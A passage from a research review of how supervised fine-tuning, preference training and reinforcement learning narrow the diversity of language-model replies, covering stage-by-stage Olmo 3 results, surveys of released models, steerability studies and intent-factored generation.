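| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
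| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

On the three open-ended tasks at the top, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all the loss of diversity in both lineages. DPO reduced Instruct's diversity by 23% on average, mostly on summaries, mathematics, code reasoning and factual questions. Reinforcement learning caused a large loss in one case, lowering Instruct's diversity on school mathematics by 37 points. That fits the theory, since a model can get full reward every time by using one familiar method.

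The 93% figure for RL-Zero understates the harm of reward training. Most of these models had changed little in other respects. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six lost 44% to 51% of their semantic diversity. One of the three was trained on a general set of prompts, and an AI judge preferred its answers to the base model's 77% of the time. Training on a reward can therefore narrow replies considerably even without earlier fine-tuning.

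Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes Think's answers alike. Without the reasoning, its answers on most tasks were about as similar as before, so they concluded that training had built the narrowness into the model. The results for summaries fit this conclusion less well. When Think summarized Reddit posts without reasoning first, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the reference version fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the added variety may have come from poor summaries.

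### Varied wording and similar stories

In story writing, Think's lexical diversity (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final checkpoint, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, so 16 stories had about as much variety as two or three unrelated ones. A researcher using only EAD would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

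The increase in lexical diversity may be partly due to repetition in the base model's stories. Base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, and EAD penalises repetition within a story as well as between stories. Raising the base model's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased its EAD from 0.23 to 0.36. Some of the lost semantic diversity was probably incoherence, since a judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

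### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A model that makes fewer mistakes usually gives less diverse answers, because wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this desirable loss of diversity from the loss of good alternatives. On six tasks whose answers a program can check, they measured semantic diversity among all 16 answers and among the correct ones alone. If a model had only stopped making errors, diversity among its correct answers would not fall.

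The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column is the loss among correct answers divided by the loss among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
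| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, about nine tenths of the loss of diversity came from dropping faulty programs. On IFEval, where replies may have to meet requirements such as a word limit, nearly all of it came from giving fewer kinds of acceptable answer. Karouzos and colleagues report broadly similar shares for most tasks but only 38% for MBPP, although the final Instruct model's scores give 62%.

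The split is only approximate because the second score requires at least two correct answers to a prompt. The base model's score therefore comes mainly from easy prompts, while the trained model's also covers harder ones. The method also depends on an automatic check for correct answers, and no program can decide which replies to a remark about Paris are acceptable. In open conversation, people or a judge model would first have to discard the poor replies, and the result would depend on the standards used.

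### How far Olmo 3 tests the single-reward explanation

The Olmo 3 results count against the idea that reward training causes most of the narrowing in every assistant. They don't directly test Gupta and colleagues' claim about dialogue agents, because the reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards rather than a reward model trained on human preferences or a measure of the user's mood. Unlike a pass-or-fail check, either of those can favour one good reply slightly over another, and training tends to amplify such differences.

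The small effect of this stage is more surprising because it used no KL penalty. Think even became slightly more diverse on average. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little variety left that reinforcement learning could only increase it.

Differences between the lineages can't isolate the effect of any one method either, because Think and Instruct had different data and different starting points.

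Rewards may also have had an indirect effect. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, was itself trained with reinforcement learning. If that training made the teacher's answers less varied, Think would have learned to give less varied answers too, and the loss would appear in the comparison as an effect of supervised fine-tuning. A cleaner experiment would use replies written by people for supervised fine-tuning, as Kirk and colleagues did with summaries, and would also measure the base model.

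### Training on human preferences

*Beyond Surface Alignment* provides a closer test of the preference stage. It compares the branching factors of DPO and PPO models from one publicly released RLHF pipeline when they write stories. The branching factor is roughly the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among at each step.

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in branching factor, to 2.35. DPO then lowered it to 2.17 and PPO to 2.19. These similar results suggest that optimising for preferences narrows a model about as much with a separate reward model as without one. Iterative DPO, which repeats the process with new comparisons, avoided part of the loss.

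Reductions of 7% or 8% in the branching factor compound with every token. If the branching factor stayed constant over a 20-token reply, the effective number of possible replies would fall by about 76% with PPO and 80% with DPO. Many of these replies could express the same meaning in different words.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity mainly to DPO and little of it to supervised fine-tuning. Liu sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. In Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, the share of such questions was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO.

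This measure counts only complete agreement, so it would miss a model's narrowing from ten kinds of answer to two. Liu also grouped answers by shared two-word phrases, so paraphrases could be put in different groups. In a larger test, the share of questions with a single group rose from 40% to 79% when Liu grouped answers by embeddings instead. Zephyr's average entropy per token, which is more sensitive to partial changes, fell from 1.18 to 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.78 after DPO, so both stages had an effect, though DPO's was still larger.

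The effect also depends on the training recipe. After DPO and RLVR, a version of the open model Tülu 3 gave answers that all fell into a single group for only 0.5% of questions. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the finished assistant, but that comparison doesn't show how much each training stage contributed.

Liu also cites a comparison of training stages by Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse. They found that diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO. Typicality bias would produce such a drop, but DPO could also narrow replies for other reasons.

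### Narrowness before fine-tuning

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that supervised fine-tuning mainly reveals a narrow range of replies left by pretraining. They sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the replies to most requests already had an average embedding similarity above 0.7. DPO and RLVR raised this similarity only modestly, and nearly the same requests had the most similar replies at each stage.

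That comparison leaves out the base models, so Fortier and colleagues studied them separately, using metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When they asked the Llama 3.1 base model to complete "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to various things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help" before that text, the model compared time to a river in 87% of completions. With the same addition, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called time a thief in 85% and 76% of completions.

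A base model imitates many kinds of writer, but these results suggest that its replies already vary little when it imitates a helpful assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then makes it write like that assistant all the time, which could explain why diversity falls so much at a stage without a reward.

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning data can give a model a new favourite metaphor. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 35 metaphors, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the sandwich metaphor and still compared time to a river in 48% of cases. When the added example instead used the model's existing favourite metaphor for a topic, that metaphor's share reached between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

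They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results don't support the second half, because five to seven copies of the sandwich example were enough to teach it. Commercial datasets can contain millions of examples, so a pattern could easily recur more often than that. Instruct also regained variety from new data, which suggests that pretraining doesn't settle how narrow an assistant will be. Metaphors on five topics may not be typical of conversation.

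### Why the studies disagree

The studies that compare the base model with later stages disagree about which stage removes the most variety.

| Study | Model | Measure | Stage with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think | Embedding distance | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct | Embedding distance | Supervised fine-tuning |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | Branching factor | Supervised fine-tuning |
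| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | Branching factor | DPO |
| Liu | Zephyr | Questions with one group of answers | DPO |

Studies disagree partly because they measure diversity differently. Branching factor and entropy measure a model's uncertainty about the next token, while embedding distance measures how much finished replies differ. A training stage can affect one more than the other. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that supervised and reward-based training affect these two kinds of diversity differently.

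Results differ even when the measure and the questions are the same, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. On TruthfulQA, Liu's benchmark, Think lost 66% of its semantic diversity at supervised fine-tuning and 13% at DPO, while Instruct lost 8% and 48%. Differences in data and starting point were enough to reverse which stage reduced diversity more. Model size may also matter. The smaller OLMo 2 model lost 42% of its branching factor at supervised fine-tuning and 21% at DPO, while the larger one lost 15% and 26%.

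The usual order of the stages also biases these comparisons against supervised fine-tuning. It nearly always comes first, when there is the most variety to remove, so any narrowing that both stages would cause is attributed to it alone. Preference training might remove much more variety if it came first. The RL-Zero models are the only ones here that skip the earlier stages, but their rewards were not human preferences.

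These comparisons suggest that the preference stage often reduces variety further, sometimes by more than supervised fine-tuning does, but its share of an assistant's total loss of variety is not fixed.

### Losing the ability to take another view

An assistant with narrow default replies may still give others when a user asks. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) examines whether training removes that ability too. A model that always advises travellers to plan a trip in detail shows what the paper calls default collapse. If it still recommends a detailed plan when a user asks for advice that values spontaneity, it has also lost steerability, the ability to adopt a perspective on request.

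Their 2,953 questions each offered two reasonable actions that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individual choice and duty to a group. They used 1,417 of the questions to train copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, and tested them on the rest. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three models, DPO on separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF with a learned reward on separate copies of Llama 3.1.

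With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions. As training continued, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side, and steerability fell to near zero in the final Llama 3.1 models. One-sided examples are therefore enough to make a model less steerable, even without a reward. DPO and RLHF also made the models favor the trained side and become less steerable.

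With DPO and RLHF, steerability fell further when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker. This agrees with the theory but differs from what Kirk and colleagues found when they changed the KL penalty. The methods may explain the difference, because Dierking and colleagues had only two possible answers and could calculate the average reward and the penalty exactly, while training on whole summaries requires estimating them from samples.

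To find out why steering failed, they asked the models which of the two actions matched a given perspective. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually failed this test too. Much less often, it identified the right action but still chose the other one. They then fine-tuned the final Llama 3.1 models on these identification questions alone. Both identification and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults.

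The recovery suggests that training had made the other perspective hard to elicit but had not erased it. It doesn't prove that failing to recognise a perspective causes the loss of steerability, because the two kinds of prompt were worded almost identically, and practice on one may have carried over to the other.

Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate how much steerability models lose in conversation. When the models answered in their own words, steerability declined later in training than it did on the multiple-choice tests, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial assistants are trained for many aims.

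Steerability matters for agents that choose an intent before wording a reply, because varied intents will not produce equally varied replies if training has made the model worse at carrying out the intents it rarely uses. Dierking and colleagues tested cultural values rather than conversational intents, so whether the same loss affects requests to ask a question or tell an anecdote is untested.

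## Surveys of released models and studies of their users

Companies rarely publish the intermediate checkpoints of their commercial assistants. Outside researchers can still send the finished models many prompts and compare the replies, which shows how varied the replies are but not why.

### The Artificial Hivemind

For *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known survey, Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 real chatbot requests that each had many acceptable answers. Creative writing accounted for 58% of them and brainstorming for 15%, with some requests in more than one category. They then sent 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the replies by embedding similarity. They report detailed results for 25 of the models.

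Within a single model, the 50 replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar replies among the 1,250 from all 25 models. These came from about eight models on average, whereas a model with a distinctive style of answer might have supplied all 50.

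For comparison, replies to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. A similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than this comparison makes it look, because two replies to the same request share a subject and usually a format, which makes their embeddings similar even if their ideas differ.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the size of this effect using replies from 43 of the original models. They compared only pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one that likened time to a river and one that likened it to a thief. When they used an AI model to identify the ideas, the median similarity was 0.70, and 20% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. When they used embedding clusters instead, the figures were 0.72 and 32%.

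A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two particular replies share an idea. But pairs with different ideas cannot account for the whole result. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This ratio is rough, because the 61% may be the share of requests whose average similarity was above 0.8 rather than the share of individual pairs.

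The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models' replies were completely interchangeable, 50 replies would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

Neither group has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that makes the comparison may be reflecting how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that most came from AI. They also found that, of the 12 topics they tried, time produced the least variety among replies from the same model, which makes it an unusually favourable example for showing repetition. Across all 12 topics, replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Most of their 15 models were newer than those Jiang and colleagues tested, so later releases had not removed the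 repetition.

### Counting useful alternatives

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two replies as different if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. A second story with the same plot and new character names does not count as different. This is a different group from the one that proposed verbalized sampling.

The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a classifier on them. On 100 further pairs, the classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so small differences between models may not mean much.

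The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real users, and draws ten replies to each. Besides counting the different replies, it calculates a utility score:

utility = [(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ)] Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here k is the number of replies, and uᵢ is the quality of reply i from 1 to 10, as scored by a reward model. nᵢ is 1 if reply i differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes that after each reply, the user asks for another with probability p, set at 0.8. Ten different replies of quality 8 have a utility of 8, while ten versions of one such reply have a utility of 1.79.

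| Model | Different replies out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |

Smaller models usually gave more varied replies than larger ones in the same family. The smallest Llama gave the most distinct replies but had a low utility score, which suggests that many of its alternatives were poor. The small Gemma model had the highest utility score, so variety did not always reduce usefulness.

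The public leaderboard on the NoveltyBench website lists every count of different replies exactly one higher than the paper does. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a rerun from December 2025, supports the paper's figures. Its count for GPT-4o mini is 2.62, compared with 2.65 in the paper.

For a human comparison, eight of the researchers each answered 100 prompts. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o replies printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Overall, the eight people gave more varied answers than three leading models did in eight attempts. A broader group might differ more, since all eight worked or studied at the same institution, but they also knew what the test was for, which may have made their answers more varied.

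The models could produce more alternatives than they normally did. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the human group's diversity. Telling a model in advance to give unique answers helped only a little.

### Newer models and human answers

The leaderboard stops at models from March 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) included newer models and compared the diversity of their replies with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Models with higher scores tended to be less diverse, with a correlation of −0.59 on the Hivemind prompts and −0.32 on NoveltyBench.

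A model can put a wide range of ideas into each reply and still repeat them from one reply to the next. GPT-5.4 did best of the models tested at naming ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible, yet 39 of its 40 lists included "quasar".

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is the most up-to-date survey, covering 105 models up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh asked each model eight times for a one-word example of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also asked it to "pick a word". The answers are single words, so counting them requires no embeddings or AI judge. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

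Parikh could compare the models' answers in 20 categories with those of American students surveyed around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of the students'. The main exception was countries, because 66% of the students named their own.

Those percentages combine repetition within a model with agreement between models. To isolate agreement, Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is large.

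Parikh also scored how much each model's answers differ from the others', using the average of −log₂ of the share of other models' answers that match its own. A score of 1 means a typical share of a half, and a score of 2 means a quarter. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest, at 1.00, and Phi-4, a small open model, scored highest, at 5.30. Among the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. A high score doesn't always mean varied answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 partly because it named gouda as a cheese in all eight attempts, when most models name cheddar.

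Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers, while some recent Claude models moved away from them. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from flagships.

### Variety over a conversation

These surveys mostly test the first reply to a single message, but earlier replies can make later ones less varied. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, took one of a model's answers to a question and built a conversation in which the user had already asked that question two or five times and received that answer each time. They then asked it again, 50 times over. The table shows how many of the 50 replies had different wording, averaged over prompts from PRISM, a collection of real users' messages.

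| Model | No earlier replies | Two earlier replies | Five earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 33.8 | 7.9 |

When a user asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days, Gemini's first replies were all worded differently. After five identical earlier replies, 44 of 50 new ones were word-for-word the same. Variety probably drops less in ordinary conversations, because few people ask a question six times without comment. In NoveltyBench, where the user asked for something different each time, earlier answers increased variety, so the effect of a conversation's history depends on what the user asks for next.

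Giving a model many characters to play does not guarantee variety. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) had models answer a personality questionnaire as 1,144 different characters and compared the results with those of 2,058 people. For most models, the characters' answers clustered more tightly than the people's, and the less typical combinations of answers were missing.

Conversations can also cover different subjects while following the same pattern. *SafeTalkCoach* (Tabarsi, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health. Simply asking a model for several conversations gave the highest embedding diversity, 0.41. The researchers' own system, which planned each conversation and varied how willing the teenager was to talk, scored 0.30. But the simpler method's conversations had nearly identical patterns of interaction, and an AI judge rated the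 planned conversations as more diverse in most comparisons. The researchers designed both the system and the judging criteria, so the examples printed in the paper are more convincing than the judge's scores.

Models may also share a template for empathetic replies. Parikh cites work by Gueorguieva and colleagues in which six models did.

### Whether users mind

For *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues had people chat with versions of a dialogue agent that differed in how repetitive and specific they were, how closely they followed the user's message and how often they asked questions. People enjoyed talking to the agent more when it repeated itself less, and also when it asked more questions, up to a point. Agents of that period often repeated whole phrases, so the finding about repetition may not apply to a current assistant that repeats an intent in new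 words. The link that Zhan and colleagues found between repeated tactics and users' reluctance to return is more relevant to such assistants, but it is only a correlation.

Both studies concern repetition that a user can see. A user who hears only once that Paris is beautiful cannot tell that the agent would have given nearly everyone the same compliment.

Low diversity may instead harm users as a group. Parikh cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which writers who had help from GPT-4 produced stories that were better but more alike. Each writer could benefit while readers of the whole collection got less variety. In another study cited there, by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), people who used a language model to generate ideas came up with more similar ideas without noticing. High user satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an assistant's replies are diverse.

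People also disagree about which reply is best. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of replies, and the votes were often split. An assistant that always gives the same reply would disappoint many people, even if that reply had the highest average rating.

Reward models may be poor at recognising when people like two replies equally. Their scores matched average human ratings less closely when replies were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. The weaker match for replies of similar quality is probably partly statistical, because removing the clearly good and bad replies leaves smaller differences to predict, which lowers almost any correlation. But if a reward model does prefer one of two equally liked replies, training on its scores can amplify that preference.

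None of this shows how much variety users want. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't address this, and call for studies of how people's expectations vary with the request. They note that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably keep naming the same one, while a group would name many. Whether an assistant should behave like the person or the group depends partly on whether users expect it to have settled opinions.

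### When one answer is better

For some requests, variety would be a fault. Someone who smells gas at home should always be told to leave the building and call for help. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues consider consistency crucial in healthcare and legal assistance, but warn that it can impose one view on everyone in matters of opinion.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) defines diversity separately for each type of task. AI judges using these definitions correlated at 0.93 with human annotations, compared with 0.81 for embedding measures and 0.67 for vocabulary measures. A sampling method based on the same categories increased variety where users would want it and kept answers consistent elsewhere. A benchmark that applies one definition of diversity to every prompt could penalise a model for giving consistent answers to prompts that call for them.

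A narrow default can also be useful when the assistant has little information about the user. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that normally suggests recipes with animal products but switches when the user turns out to be vegan. Such a default does little harm as long as the assistant can still depart from it.

Consistency is useful only if the repeated answer is right. When Nam and colleagues put a wrong answer to a spatial reasoning problem into the assistant's earlier turns, accuracy fell by an average of 37%. Even in an emergency, only part of the reply needs to stay fixed. An assistant could always tell a user to leave the building but vary whether it also offers reassurance or asks if anyone is hurt.

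### Why surveys cannot identify the cause

A survey has no earlier versions of each model to test, so it cannot show whether narrow replies came from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Comparing finished models doesn't solve this, because they differ in many ways at once. In the NoveltyBench results, the 405-billion-parameter Llama gave more varied replies than the 70-billion one, although larger models usually gave less varied replies. The smaller Llama was also a later version, so the difference could be due to its size or its training. The negative correlation between capability and diversity is hard to interpret for the same reason.

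Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may be similar because they share training data or were trained on text from other models, but they did not test either explanation. Companies do not disclose enough about their data for outsiders to check.

Researchers who survey released models could also mistake the effect of a default setting for an effect of training. Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make a model's answers almost identical, but 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before, apparently because the providers ignored the setting. Turning off written reasoning in 25 models that let users do so raised their average departure from other models' answers from 1.54 to 2.10.

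Two models' training histories occasionally rule out some causes of the difference between their scores. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, but they scored 1.61 and 3.23 in Parikh's survey. Training after the original pretraining must account for much of that gap, which narrowed but remained when Parikh requested a temperature of 0. V3.2 had both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

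## Experiments with intents written out in words

An assistant that usually gives similar replies can often produce different ones. In NoveltyBench, leading models matched the variety of a group of people when the user kept asking for a different answer. Several recent methods try to bring out this range by having the model write a short plan, such as "ask about museums", and then a reply that follows it. The plan plays the same role as the choice of expert in a mixture-of-experts agent. Because the plan is written in ordinary words, developers don't have to train a sub-model for every intent.

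A method that has the model write a plan before replying can fail in two ways. The model may write the same plan nearly every time, which only moves the collapse from replies to plans. Or it may write varied plans but give its usual reply regardless.

### Intent factored generation

In intent factored generation (IFG), the model first writes an intent, usually a few keywords or a short summary. It then writes the reply using both the user's message and the intent. *Intent Factored Generation* describes two ways to set this up: putting a few examples of the format in the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on conversations in which another model has added keywords to each reply.

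Separating the intent from the wording lets developers sample the intent at a higher temperature. In an ordinary reply, a high temperature affects every word, so sentences tend to become incoherent before the ideas become much more varied. An intent is only a few words long, and changing one of them can change the subject of the reply.

Suppose a user mentions a trip to Paris. The model plans a compliment with probability 0.85, and a question, an anecdote or a joke with probability 0.05 each. Sampling the intent at a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of a compliment to 0.58 and raises the others to 0.14 each, which increases the effective number of intents from 1.8 to 3.1. The model can still word the reply at a low temperature.

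The paper justifies the two temperatures with an identity. The joint entropy of an intent and a reply equals the entropy of the intent plus the entropy left in the reply for someone who knows the intent. It also equals the entropy of the reply plus the uncertainty about the intent for someone who has read the reply. Setting the two sums equal gives

H(reply) = H(intent) + H(reply given intent) − H(intent given reply)

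Suppose each of the four intents has ten equally likely wordings, and no two intents share a wording. A reader can then tell the intent from the reply, so the last term is zero. Raising the intent temperature increases the entropy of the reply from 0.59 + 2.30 = 2.89 to 1.14 + 2.30 = 3.45 (the terms are rounded), and the effective number of replies from 18 to 31.

If the model ignored the intent and drew from the same ten wordings every time, a reply would carry no information about its intent. The last term would then cancel the first, and the effective number of replies would stay at 10 whatever the intent temperature. Older latent-variable agents had the same fault, known as posterior collapse. Sampling the wording at a very high temperature would also break the link between intent and reply, so the paper keeps that temperature lower.

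A higher intent temperature doesn't always raise the entropy of replies, though the paper concludes that it "unambiguously" does. The change can also affect the middle term. If compliments had 100 wordings and the other three intents had one each, the same rise in temperature would cut the effective number of replies from 90 to 45. The intents would still have become more varied, so a researcher who counted only wordings would draw the wrong conclusion.

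Raising the temperature also does little to restore diversity after severe collapse. If training had given the compliment a probability of 0.9997 and each of the other intents 0.0001, a temperature of 2 would raise the effective number of intents only from 1.00 to 1.18.

### Results on chat and news comments

The chat experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. The other had the same training, but its data also contained an intent, written as keywords, for every assistant reply. The researchers sampled both copies at many temperatures. At every level of semantic entropy, the copy that wrote intents scored higher on a reward model. It also did better when they measured diversity by self-BLEU or quality by perplexity.

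All these scores are computed automatically. The researchers tried using GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality but dropped them because neither reliably picked the better reply when one or both were close to gibberish. The diversity scores also depend on a judge model. The paper calls its results consistent across judges, but on 400 sets of 15 texts the correlations between three judge models were only 0.66, 0.38 and 0.31. This kind of judge does have the advantage of treating most gibberish as alike. When the researchers raised both temperatures until the model produced random characters, semantic entropy fell from 1.83 to 0.12, whereas most diversity measures would have risen.

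In the second experiment, the researchers collected about 556,000 Reddit comments on news articles and fine-tuned models on them with and without keywords. In one example, the keywords "Serial killer, Code blue" go with a comment that begins "Serial killer vibes". They generated 15 comments on each of 100 articles. At high levels of semantic entropy, comments written from intents were more coherent than those written without them, and IFG also reached the highest diversity. The researchers claim no such advantage at low levels. Writing the keywords made generation about 60% slower.

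In a version that used only prompting, intents made comments from both the base model and the instruction-tuned model more diverse, but the instruction-tuned model's comments remained clearly less diverse than the base model's.

#### Equal temperatures

The researchers also tested IFG with the same temperature for both stages, to separate the effect of writing an intent from the effect of sampling it at a higher temperature. On chat and news comments, the version with the higher intent temperature gave better quality at a given level of diversity. On chat, its reward was more than 25% higher at some high levels of diversity. The programming results, given as the number of problems solved out of 182, show both effects.

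| Sampling method | Average for one attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34 | 48 |
| Intents, equal temperatures | 31 | 52 |
| Intents, higher temperature for the intent | 30 | 55 |

Writing out intents and sampling them at a higher temperature each seem to help solve a few more problems over ten attempts, though the differences are small. Single attempts became slightly less accurate, which matters for a dialogue agent because it normally sends one reply and can't check ten of them against a test.

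In mathematics, the higher intent temperature made no difference. Intents helped even when the model always chose the most likely next word, apparently because they led it to work in smaller steps. These results are therefore poor evidence that IFG works by varying intents.

#### Toxicity and the limits of the evidence

The greater variety included more unpleasant replies. The researchers scored the chat replies on 14 traits with Perspective API, an automatic service for moderating online comments. Compared with ordinary DPO, IFG significantly improved five scores, mostly for coherence and substance, and significantly worsened five related to toxicity.

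The researchers suspect that broader sampling produces undesirable replies that the model would otherwise rarely give. The arithmetic of temperature supports this. If a harmful intent has a probability of 1% and a harmless one has 99%, a temperature of 2 raises the harmful one to about 9%. They suggest filtering each intent before the model writes the reply, but don't test this.

Nothing in the training prevents the intents from collapsing. If DPO adjusts the keywords along with the replies, it can concentrate probability on a few intents, and a higher temperature only flattens whatever distribution remains. The researchers acknowledge that they judged the diversity of intents only through the replies, so their results don't show whether preference training narrowed the intents, or how often a reply matched its keywords.

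They also tried IFG with reinforcement learning on mathematics. After 50 steps of GRPO, a small Qwen model that wrote intents solved 50.9% of test problems, while the same model without intents solved at most 49.2%. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether intents stay varied when the model is trained on a reward.

### Shielding intents from fine-tuning

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) taught a model to write intents during pretraining, then left the intents out of later training so that fine-tuning would not narrow them.

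#### A gap that widens with model size

They first asked released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features, such as its location, genre and main character's name. The diversity score was the average entropy of these labels.

Larger base models produced more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally produced less varied ones, so the gap between the two widened with size. Prompting the instruction-tuned models to write down ideas first, as in the prompted form of IFG, did not close the gap, probably because their ideas had become less varied too.

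Springer and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely a model fits its fine-tuning data. Among the models they trained, those that predicted the fine-tuning data better told less varied stories, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. A larger model can fit the data more closely, so it picks up more of the data's narrowness. This agrees with the large losses of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found at the supervised stage.

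#### How the training works

Their method treats a reply to a given message as the result of two choices:

P(reply) = Σ R(intent) Q(reply given intent)

where the sum runs over all intents. R is the probability of choosing each intent, and Q is the probability of each reply that could carry it out. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. Springer and colleagues wanted to keep R from pretraining, which covers a huge range of text, and take Q from fine-tuning, which teaches the model to be helpful.

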